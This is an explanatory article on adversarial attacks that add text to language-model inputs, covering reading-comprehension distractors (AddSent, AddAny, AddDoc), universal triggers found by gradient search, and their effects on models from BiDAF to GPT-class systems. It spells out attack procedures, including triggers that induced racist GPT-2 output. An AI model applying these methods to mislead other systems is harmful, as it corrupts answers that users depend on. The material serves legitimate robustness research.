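# Adversarial attacks that add text to a language model's input, and whether the added text changes its meaning

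## What are these attacks, and what could "unchanged meaning" mean?

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to make the model err by changing its input text. Many attacks alter the existing words by swapping in synonyms or introducing typing errors. Others keep every original word and add new ones, such as a sentence at the end of a paragraph or three words at the start of a film review. Most definitions of an adversarial example in text require the change to preserve the input's meaning. Added words usually bring new information, so it is not immediately clear whether attacks that add text can meet this requirement.

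Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested BiDAF, a neural network for question answering, on a Wikipedia paragraph about the quarterback Peyton Manning. The paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF's answer changed to "Jeff Dean".

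The new sentence is irrelevant to the question. It shares only some words and a general structure with the question, and is about a different man, a different game, and a shirt number instead of an age. Anyone who could answer the question before can still answer it. But the paragraph now contains a new statement about Jeff Dean, so whether it "means the same" depends on what has to stay the same.

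BiDAF is an old model. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best systems passed the human score on this test in September 2018. Stronger models still have this problem. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reports that distracting material at the end of a prompt cut their accuracy by up to 60%.

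### Three tasks and their scores

In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. The correct class for "a thoroughly delightful film" is positive. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a common source of test material. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 11,855 sentences from film reviews and 215,154 phrases from those sentences, which annotators rated on a slider with 25 positions.

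In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch, and is neutral on whether some puppies are chasing a stick. The researchers collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs and counted a label as correct if at least three people had chosen it. About 98% of the pairs had such a label, but only 58% got the same label from all five people. The "correct answer" in this field is therefore the one most annotators chose, and on some inputs that majority is narrow.

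The task in the Super Bowl example is extractive reading comprehension, in which the model answers a question by picking a span of words from a given paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the standard dataset, *SQuAD*, which has 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". When asked what causes precipitation to fall, the model should pick the span "gravity".

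The usual measure for the two classification tasks is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model's output is correct. The usual measure for answer spans is F1, which gives credit for partial overlap. Suppose the correct span is "gravity" and the model returns "under gravity". Half of the returned words are right (precision P = 1/2), and the answer covers the whole correct span (recall R = 1). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), here 2/3, whereas an exact-match test would give zero. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually report it as a percentage.

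Both measures compare the model's output with an answer fixed before any text is added. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put "bad bad bad" in front of positive film reviews, a classifier's accuracy on them fell from 91% to 38%. The 38% measures how often the model still gave the original label, but not how many people would have done so after reading the longer text.

### Kinds of attack and access to the model

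Researchers do not agree on a definition of an adversarial example. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, but note that much of the literature uses a narrower definition, often a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also expects the altered sample to resemble the original, for instance by some measure of distance. For added text, it helps to focus instead on the correct output, and define an adversarial example as an input altered so that a model errs although people know the correct output.

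Jia and Liang call attacks that add text "concatenative". Such an attack takes an example (p, q, a) and adds a sentence s to the paragraph p, leaving the question q and the answer a unchanged. The result, (p + s, q, a), assumes that a is still the correct answer after s is added.

The Jeff Dean sentence is input-specific because its wording mirrors one question, so it would be of little use against a question about rainfall. A universal attack adds the same sequence to almost any input for a task. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found that putting the words "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews lowered a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They call such a sequence a universal trigger. Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can paste it in front of a text without knowing anything about the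 model.

How an attacker finds text to add depends on their access to the model. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Wallace and colleagues searched with white-box access, using the model's gradients (how the error responds to small changes in the input), and then showed that their triggers also worked on models not used in the search. Jia and Liang's main attack is black-box. It tries a handful of candidate sentences on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

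An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack has to cause a particular one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, and it can differ a lot from the loss in accuracy. Wallace and colleagues tried to make reading comprehension models answer "new york" to questions beginning with "where". They counted only exact matches as successes, so any other wrong answer lowered the model's F1 without raising the success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use the same term in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* for how often a search finds an altered version of an input that fools the model, so success rates from different papers are not always comparable.

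### Why images allow invisible changes and text mostly does not

The demand that an adversarial example be "the same" input as the original owes much to image recognition, where it is easy to state. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how so little can do so much. Take a linear model, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. With weights w, an image x and a change η, the new score is

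w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

An attacker who may shift each number by at most ε raises the score most by shifting every number by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the image has n numbers and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score rises by εmn. The total effect grows with n, even though no number shifts by more than ε. With 150,000 numbers, an ε of 0.007 and an m of 0.01, the score would rise by 10.5.

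Digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step this format can record, was enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. The basic observation still holds, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye but get different labels. No viewer can tell that such a picture has changed, so there is no need to argue about its meaning.

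Text is discrete, so a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), this makes it unclear how to measure the distance between two texts, and it means an attacker cannot simply follow gradients to the nearest text that fools the model. Readers also notice a changed word, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of deleting a negation, which changes a sentence's sentiment. Morris and colleagues conclude that an "indistinguishable" change has no clear counterpart in text.

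Character-level attacks are an exception, but one that doesn't extend to attacks that add whole words. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes attacks that insert invisible characters or replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, so that the reader sees the same sentence while the model receives different symbols. Look-alikes still work to some extent. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports one for the digit 7 that people read easily but most popular chatbots failed to recognise.

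Image attacks need not be invisible either. The sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) is conspicuous and works on many different images, so it is fairly similar to the universal trigger. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the right restriction on an attack depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to preserve the content, but can crop the video or film it off a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. In other situations, the input only has to look innocent and need not resemble any particular original. Most readers would find a string like "zoning tapping fiennes" suspicious, whether or not it changes a review's meaning.

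Jia and Liang also contrast reading comprehension models with image classifiers. They consider the image classifier oversensitive because it treats two pictures as different when they are the same in every way that matters. They diagnose the opposite fault, overstability, in reading comprehension models. For a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, such a model may accept a sentence about where Tadakatsu moved in 1881, because it does not detect that the changed name and date make it a different statement. This diagnosis depends on comparing the distractor with a sentence that would answer the question. If one instead compares the paragraph before and after the addition, the model also looks oversensitive, because its answer changed when it should not have.

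### Three standards of sameness

When somebody adds text to an input, three things may or may not survive:

- the original words, all still there and in the same order;
- the meaning of the whole, so that the longer text conveys what the shorter one did, no more and no less (a meaning-preserving change);
- the correct output, so that people would give the longer text the same class, label or answer (a label-preserving change).

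Concatenative attacks keep the original words by definition, but this doesn't guarantee that the meaning or the correct output stays the same. Meaning and correct output are easy to confuse. Morris and colleagues explain that many attacks preserve meaning in order to keep the correct output fixed, since a text with the same meaning should have the same right answer. But the correct output can change even when the meaning is preserved. If the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct class.

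With added text, the more common problem is that the meaning changes while the correct answer stays the same. Suppose a passage consists of one sentence, "The bakery on Mill Street opens at seven," and the question is when that bakery opens. Adding "The bakery on Hill Road opens at nine" leaves the original words intact, and the correct answer is still seven. But the passage now contains a fact about a second bakery that no reader could have got from the original, so its meaning as a whole has changed. Jia and Liang accept additions of this sort. They require that a person would still judge the old answer correct, which makes the example valid, and that the new input be in some sense close to the old one, but they do not require it to have the same meaning.

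Suppose the added sentence is instead "Since Monday, the bakery on Mill Street has opened at eight." The original words are all still there, but the passage now describes a change of hours, so the correct answer is "eight" rather than "seven." If a test still counted "seven" as correct, it would record a successful attack when a model correctly answered "eight."

Cases in between depend on what readers take the words to refer to. If the addition were only "The bakery opens at nine," readers would have to decide whether it meant the same bakery. Bowman and colleagues ran into this problem with NLI. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same event, but is neutral if there were two boats. They largely avoided the problem by having annotators treat both sentences of a pair as captions for the same photograph. Readers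 of a paragraph with an added sentence get no such instruction.

In sentiment classification the correct output is a judgement on the text as a whole, and an addition can shift it by degrees. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took this into account when they tested five models on tweets to airlines. They added random web links and user names to some tweets and expected the prediction to stay the same; depending on the model, between 7.4% and 24.8% of these tests failed. To others they added phrases such as "You are lame." Here they expected only that the sentiment would not become more positive, since a hostile remark may well make a tweet more negative, and a model that registers this has made no mistake. (In 34.6% of cases one commercial model did rate the tweet as clearly more positive.)

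Tests of universal triggers usually make no such allowance. Arockiaraj and colleagues put one of their generated triggers, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", in front of a review that praises a film for being as surreal as a dream. The review itself is unchanged, and only "positive" counts as correct, though a person who read the whole text might well hesitate to call it positive.

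## How do added sentences mislead reading comprehension models?

When Jia and Liang published their attack in 2017, the best system on SQuAD had an F1 of 84.7%, not far below the human score of 91.2%. They doubted that such scores showed understanding. Many SQuAD questions ask for a particular type of phrase, such as a date or a person's name, and the correct phrase is often near words that also appear in the question. A model that relies on this pattern can score well without understanding the paragraph. An attacker can expose such a model by adding a second phrase of the same type, near the same words, that doesn't answer the question.

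To measure the effect, they add a sentence s to the paragraph of each example (p, q, a) in a test set D and average the F1 scores of the model f as usual:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ F1(f(p + s, q), a).

The attacker can choose a different s for each question and each model, but s must not contradict a. Jia and Liang call such a sentence "compatible".

### Turning a question into a distractor

Their main attack, AddSent, generates the added sentence in four steps. Their example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

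First, a program changes some of the question's words. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that records relations between words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe that has the same part of speech. GloVe is a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". The question is now "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" This step is meant to guarantee compatibility, because a statement that answers the new question should not answer the original one. If the program finds no word to change, it adds nothing to the example.

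The second step supplies a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and wrote one fake answer for each by hand. The fake answer for any person's name is "Jeff Dean", which is why that name appears in the paragraph about the Super Bowl. In the ABC example, the software classifies the correct answer only as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

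Next, a set of about 50 handwritten rules combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule covers questions that consist of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Here it produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

This sentence is grammatical, but many others are not, because the rules are incomplete and the parser makes mistakes. In the fourth step, five crowdworkers therefore edit each sentence independently, and three more reject versions that are ungrammatical or incompatible. AddSent runs the model on the paragraph with each of the remaining versions, up to five, and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. If no version remains, the original example goes into the test unchanged, so the average score includes some questions with no distractor.

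Jia and Liang always add the sentence at the end of the paragraph, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". They avoid the beginning because readers would expect a topic sentence there, and the middle because the added sentence might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

### Attacks with less access, or with no grammar

AddOneSent is a simpler version that adds one of the approved sentences at random. It never runs the model, so every model gets the same sentence.

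AddAny searches for the sequence of ten words, grammatical or not, that most reduces the model's performance. It needs no crowdworkers, but it requires much more access to the model. The search starts with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each one, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1.

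Expected F1 takes into account all the answers the model considers, and not just its top choice. If P(b) is the probability that the model assigns to an answer b, the search minimises

Σ P(b) · F1(b, a).

Suppose the correct answer is "Prague" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, with the rest on answers that share no words with it. One new word in the added text lowers that probability to 0.7. The model still answers "Prague", so the F1 of its top answer is still 1, but the expected F1 has dropped from 0.9 to 0.7. The search can therefore detect that the new word helped, even though the answer hasn't changed yet.

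The search stops when the top answer has an F1 of zero, or after six passes over the ten positions. If three passes haven't been enough, the search adds four new random sequences. A single question can take thousands of queries, so Jia and Liang ran all their tests on a random sample of 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The search produces gibberish that contains many of the question's words. AddCommon runs the same search with only common words, to test whether an attack works without using the question's words.

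### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on BiDAF and another neural network, Match-LSTM. They used a single-model version and an ensemble version of each, where an ensemble combines the predictions of several copies. The table gives the average F1 of these four systems.

| Attack | Added text | Access to the model | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 75.7 |
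| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Answers to a few queries | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or words from the question | Probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 6.7 |

AddAny and AddCommon differ only in whether the search can use words from the question, so those words account for the gap of about 39 points between them. But repeating words from the question can't be the whole explanation, because AddCommon still lowered the models' scores by nearly 30 points.

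To check whether the attacks worked beyond the four systems they were developed on, Jia and Liang ran AddSent on twelve other published models. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, and every model lost at least 27 points. People lost only 3.4 points when they read paragraphs with an AddOneSent sentence.

A high score on ordinary questions gave little protection against AddSent. The BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0% to 34.2%, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader, an older design, fell from 69.3% to 37.8%. The best result under AddSent was 46.6%, from the single version of Mnemonic Reader. This model has a layer that relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, and Jia and Liang suggest that the layer helps it collect the evidence for the correct answer. They did not test this by removing the layer.

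### Where the wrong answers came from

To separate the effect of the distractor from ordinary mistakes, Jia and Liang looked only at questions that a model had answered exactly right before the addition. In 96.6% of the failures AddSent caused, the model's new answer overlapped with the added sentence. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer separately, so one can fall in the distractor and the other in the original passage, which can make the answer very long. In 5.0% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the answer ran to more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set.

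In a sample of 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, 75 of the distractors had a changed name, 33 had an antonym and 17 had a different number or date (some had more than one change). One question asked how Kenya curbs corruption. The distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption", which does not say how any country curbs it.

The models held up better on short questions. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. AddSent may change only one word of the question when it creates the distractor. The distractor then still shares many words with a long question, but changing one word of a short question can remove most of the overlap.

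The ensemble also did better when the original paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. The two shared a sequence of four words in 41.5% of the ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. We would expect both patterns if the model compares each sentence with the question and favours the closest match. Such a model would be less likely to choose a distractor that has lost most of the question's words, or any distractor when the sentence containing the true answer already uses the question's phrasing.

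Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, argue that models learn from their training data to pick sentences that resemble the question. In most SQuAD examples, the sentence with the answer is structured like the question. A model can therefore get most training examples right by relying on this similarity, without learning that a similar sentence may be about something else.

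### Do distractors for one model fool another?

Jia and Liang ran the examples that AddSent and AddAny had found for each of their four main systems on the other three. AddSent's distractors were almost as effective on other systems. The systems averaged 31.3% on distractors chosen against them and 36.1% on those chosen against another system. AddAny's distractors were much less effective on other systems, with averages of 6.7% and 51.0%.

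Ten words that AddAny found for a different model thus lowered scores less than a random AddOneSent sentence, which needs no model. This is probably because AddAny adjusts every word to one model's probabilities and so picks up that model's quirks, whereas AddSent chooses among a few human-approved sentences that all resemble the question. AddSent's choice still transfers to some extent, since sentences that had fooled one model were harder for the others than random ones. AddAny's text transferred well only between closely related models. Text found for the BiDAF ensemble reduced the single BiDAF model's score to 25.0%, but left the single Match-LSTM model at 48.8%.

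Grammatical distractors still transfer between much newer models. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence to each case in a multiple-choice medical exam. In one case, the correct answer was "smudge cells", but a model switched to "teardrop cells" when the added sentence was "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers". GPT-OSS-120B wrote several such sentences for every wrong option, and the researchers kept the one for each case that moved GPT-OSS-120B furthest towards a wrong answer.

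Nine other open models, including some trained for medicine and some that reason before answering, lost 19 to 32 percentage points of accuracy. That was 9 to 20 points more than they lost on an earlier set with the same types of distractor but without this selection, so distractors that are hard for one model again tended to be hard for others.

Hong and colleagues also checked that the added sentence itself lowered accuracy. They blocked attention to it in four models, so the models could not use it when processing any later word. Average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to its level without the added sentence.

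### Other positions and other kinds of test

Wang and Bansal tested whether AddSent misleads models because they give too much weight to the end of a paragraph, where it always puts the distractor. They used a stronger version of BiDAF, which was among the top three single models on SQuAD at the start of 2018. Its F1 was 84.65% on the original paragraphs, 42.45% with the distractor at the end, 41.46% with it at the beginning, and 40.48% with it at a random position. Position therefore made almost no difference to this model, which had ordinary training, but it matters a great deal to a model trained on distractors in a fixed place.

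Wang and Bansal also wrote a more varied version of the attack, AddSentDiverse. It inserts the distractor at a random position and can use any SQuAD answer of the right type as the fake answer, so people's names no longer all become "Jeff Dean".

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) describes a variant of AddSent for RACE, a multiple-choice test. The variant combines an altered question with one of its wrong options, so it doesn't need to generate a fake answer. In 28.9% of the questions, the program found no word to replace. AddSent would leave such a question alone, but this variant inserts "not". It runs twice for each question, using a different wrong option each time, and adds both resulting sentences to the passage at random positions.

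### Whole documents

HotpotQA is a dataset of questions designed to require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, which the model receives along with eight others. One question depends on the facts that the singer Sachin Warrier once worked for Tata Consultancy Services and that the company has its headquarters in Mumbai. If no other article mentions a headquarters, a model can find "Mumbai" by looking for the word "headquarters", without reading about Warrier. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found such a shortcut in 26 of the 50 questions they inspected.

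Their attack, AddDoc, adds an article that makes the shortcut unreliable. It copies the article about Tata, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, "Valencia Street Circuit". The name has to change because a copy that placed Tata's headquarters in Delhi would contradict the correct answer. With the new name, the article describes a different organisation, one Warrier never worked for. A model that only searches for a headquarters now finds two cities.

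Each article that AddDoc adds replaces one of the eight irrelevant ones, so the total stays at ten and the attack is not purely concatenative. The two relevant articles remain in full.

Jiang and Bansal report exact match, the share of answers identical to the correct one. Adding four documents for each article containing the answer lowered their baseline model's score from 42.32% to 26.67%. In 96.3% of the failures, the model's answer included text from an added document, almost the same share as for AddSent. The score of a version also trained to mark the sentences supporting its answer fell less, from 43.12% to 34.00%. This suggests that part of the problem was training that rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model found them.

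### The same attacks on newer models

AddSent still worked on the pretrained models that replaced BiDAF. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) used the original AddSent data to test two sizes of the language model ELECTRA, which they had trained further on SQuAD. Exact match fell from 78.16% to 53.99% for the 14-million-parameter model and from 85.46% to 68.90% for the 110-million-parameter model. The larger model lost fewer points.

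*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested general-purpose models with only three worked examples in the prompt. AddSentDiverse distractors lowered F1 from 89.64% to 68.04% for text-davinci-003 and from 80.65% to 57.99% for gpt-3.5-turbo. These drops are about half as large as the one for Wang and Bansal's model, but part of the improvement may be due to an easier test. Wang and Bansal recorded the worst result from several distractors per question, whereas Ye and colleagues used distractors that a software toolkit had generated.

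AddDoc, on the other hand, no longer lowered scores on some later models. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three open language models on 2,000 of its examples, and none lost any F1. The largest, Llama-2-70B, went from 53.9% to 54.6%. They conclude that these models rely less on matching words than earlier ones did.

They then wrote distractors that imitate the reasoning as well as the wording. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. An added paragraph places the team's playoff games at the "Maple Leaf Arena", and a second gives that arena a capacity of 4,500. Together they lead step by step to a wrong answer, and only the difference between "home" and "playoff" shows that it is wrong. (Teams do play some playoff games at home, so the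 distinction is a fine one, but one of the original articles names the home arena outright.)

These paragraphs reduced GPT-3.5's F1 from 77.2% to 52.7%. GPT-4 lost 14 points when four were added. To test whether the complete chain mattered, Bhuiya and colleagues also added paragraphs that did not connect with each other. Llama-2-70B lost 15.6 points with connected paragraphs and 12.8 with unconnected ones, and the other two open models showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unconnected paragraphs. Similar content was therefore enough to cause most of the drop, and the false chain increased it in only some models.

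Added text that resembled the question also misled some later reasoning models more than random text did. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on MuSiQue, another dataset whose questions combine facts from several texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% on the original questions, 85.0% with a random document added, and 37.4% with a distractor that a language model had written for the question. The type of text made little difference for DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell from 80.0% to 69.0% with random documents and to 67.2% with tailored ones.

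The tailored distractors in this test did not go through the same checks as AddSent's. Lee and colleagues describe a filter to remove distractors that might help a model solve the problem, whereas AddSent's crowdworkers looked for sentences that contradict the correct answer. If some of the tailored distractors contradicted the correct answer, part of Gemini's 50-point loss would reflect a changed question rather than a distracted model.

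## How are universal triggers found, and how well do they work?

AddSent and AddAny create new text for each question, whereas an attacker searches only once for a universal trigger, which is text that works on average across many inputs.

Wallace and colleagues write this search as a minimisation problem. Let x be an input from a dataset, s the trigger, f the model and ỹ the output the attacker wants. The loss L measures how far the model is from giving that output. In classification, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to ỹ, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. The attacker wants the trigger with the lowest expected loss over the dataset:

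s* = argmin_s E_x[L(ỹ, f(s; x))],

where "s; x" means the trigger followed by the input. In an attack on favourable film reviews, x ranges over positive reviews and ỹ is "negative". Wallace and colleagues searched on one part of each dataset and tested the trigger on another, so their results show its effect on inputs that played no part in the search.

### Choosing a replacement word

Wallace and colleagues start with an arbitrary trigger and improve it word by word, using a shortcut adapted from an earlier attack called HotFlip. Trying every possible trigger would take too long, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and the attacker would have to run the model on many inputs for each one.

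The shortcut relies on embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Words are discrete, but the loss changes smoothly as a vector moves. Let e be the embedding of the current trigger word and g the gradient of the loss at e, averaged over a batch of inputs. If another word has the embedding e′, a first-order (straight-line) approximation of the loss after the swap is

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e)·g.

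L(e) is the same for every candidate, so the best replacement is the word with the lowest value of (e′ − e)·g.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the current word is at (0, 0) and the average gradient is (2, −1). Three candidates then get these scores:

- (−1, 1) scores (−1)(2) + (1)(−1) = −3.
- (1, 0) scores (1)(2) + (0)(−1) = 2.
- (−0.5, −0.5) scores (−0.5)(2) + (−0.5)(−1) = −0.5.

The rule picks the word at (−1, 1), which should lower the loss by about 3, while the word at (1, 0) should raise it. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but the calculation is still one such product for each word in the vocabulary. Wallace and colleagues report that scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once.

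The approximation is reliable only close to the current embedding, and other words' embeddings may be far away, so a replacement with an excellent score can turn out to be useless. The search therefore uses the scores only to draw up a shortlist, then runs the model to measure the actual loss for each word on it.

### Beam search

The attacker first chooses the trigger's length and fills it with a repeated neutral word, such as "the the the". The search puts this text in front of a batch of inputs and uses the gradients to shortlist perhaps 20 words for each position. It tests these words one position at a time, from left to right, and keeps the word with the lowest loss at each. It then repeats the process with new batches.

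Beam search keeps several sequences at each step instead of one, because the best word for the first position may combine badly with everything that could follow it. With a beam size of five and 20 candidates per position, the search tests up to 100 sequences at each step and keeps the best five.

Wallace and colleagues found that a wider beam improved attacks on classifiers little, if at all, so they used a beam size of one for sentiment. For reading comprehension they used a beam size of five, which helped considerably. They also restarted the search from random words and reached similar losses, so a model can have many effective triggers.

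The search may not need a dataset. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, ran it with a single example. Because one example gives an unreliable gradient, they averaged the gradients over ten altered copies of its embeddings, made, for instance, by adding a little random noise. In most of their tests, the better of their two versions achieved more than half the success rate of the original method, though it failed on some convolutional networks. On film reviews, 16 of the 21 trigger words they compared were the same as with the original method, which suggests that the triggers depend more on the model than on the texts used in the search.

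### A parallel method

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also published a similar attack in 2019, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, with a different replacement rule. They move the current word's embedding a step along the gradient, or against it to target a particular wrong class, and then switch to the word whose embedding is closest in direction to the result.

In the example above, a step of size 1 against the gradient leads from (0, 0) to (−2, 1). Of the three candidates, (−1, 1) is closest to that direction, so both rules select the same word. With a fourth word at (−3, −1), the two rules would give different results. Wallace and colleagues' rule would select the new word, because its score of −5 is better than the −3 for (−1, 1). Behjati and colleagues' rule would still select (−1, 1), because its direction is closer to that of (−2, 1). Wallace and colleagues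 also tried a close variant of Behjati and colleagues' method, which switches to the word nearest the end of the step, and found that their own rule converged faster.

Behjati and colleagues tested their attack on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their main model was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. Adding the single word "abandonware" to the start of every article reduced the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%. Two words reduced it to 30.1%, and ten to 25.0%, which is what a model would score if it gave every article the same label. The attacked model labeled most articles as science and technology. Five random words reduced its accuracy by only about 5%, so nearly all of the attack's effect came from searching for the right words.

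The effect of a single word depended on the model and on the word's position. One word at the start of the article lowered accuracy by only four or five points in two other versions of the LSTM, one of which reads the text in both directions. In the main model, one word at the end reduced accuracy only to 88.7%. Three words at the start, however, reduced accuracy to below 29% in all three models.

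### Triggers for film reviews

The search that produced "zoning tapping fiennes" for positive reviews excluded opinion words. Without this restriction, it could have returned a trivial trigger such as "amazing" for negative reviews. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews lowered accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%.

Longer triggers reduce accuracy more. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, a three-word trigger reduced it to 29.1%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. But longer triggers are easier to notice, which is one reason later researchers, including Arockiaraj and colleagues, looked for triggers that read like normal English.

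Wallace and colleagues also attacked a sentiment model based on ELMo, whose embeddings depend on the surrounding words. ELMo has no fixed list of word vectors to search, so they searched over characters instead. Adding the four characters "u^{b" lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

The same search worked on other tasks. In natural language inference, adding one word was often enough to cause errors, partly because the models had learned accidental patterns in their training data. For GPT-2, a model that generates text, the search found a trigger that led to racist output and also worked on a larger version of the model.

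### Triggers for reading comprehension

For SQuAD, the target answers were "new york" for "where" questions, "january 2014" for "when", "donald trump" for "who", and a phrase about killing Americans for "why". Each trigger goes in front of the paragraph and contains its target answer, and the search finds the words around that answer. One trigger for "where" questions begins with punctuation and continues "where new york may area where they".

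Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using BiDAF, then tested them on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently, one using ELMo and the other building them up from characters. As a control, they also added the target answer alone. In the table, the control's success rate comes before each arrow, and the full trigger's comes after it.

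| Question word | BiDAF (%) | QANet (%) | BiDAF with ELMo (%) | BiDAF with characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 → 31.6 | 3.2 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 49.7 | 0.0 → 20.6 |
| Who | 13.8 → 48.3 | 14.5 → 21.9 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| When | 28.6 → 44.0 | 19.2 → 20.8 | 26.5 → 31.4 | 7.7 → 18.0 |
| Where | 16.9 → 46.7 | 5.4 → 9.4 | 0.6 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 9.4 |

On BiDAF, the words surrounding the target answer in the trigger made a large difference for all four question types. On other models, part of the apparent transfer comes from the target answer itself. QANet answered "january 2014" to 20.8% of "when" questions with the full trigger, and almost as often when only the date was added. The "why" trigger transferred much better, and was more effective on the ELMo version of BiDAF than on the model used to find it.

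To make the triggers less specific to one model, Wallace and colleagues searched again with two copies of BiDAF that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The new "where" trigger succeeded on 30.7% of questions against the ELMo version, up from 5.9%, and the new "who" trigger succeeded on 33.5% against the character version, up from 15.4%. The search returned the same "why" trigger as before, and in two other cases transfer got slightly worse.

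Deleting words from these triggers always made them weaker against BiDAF, but could make them stronger against the ELMo version. Some of the words evidently only exploited quirks of BiDAF. The shortened "why" trigger reached 72.9% against the ELMo version, but this figure does not measure transfer alone, because Wallace and colleagues chose the deletions by testing them on that model.

### Why the model picks the planted answer

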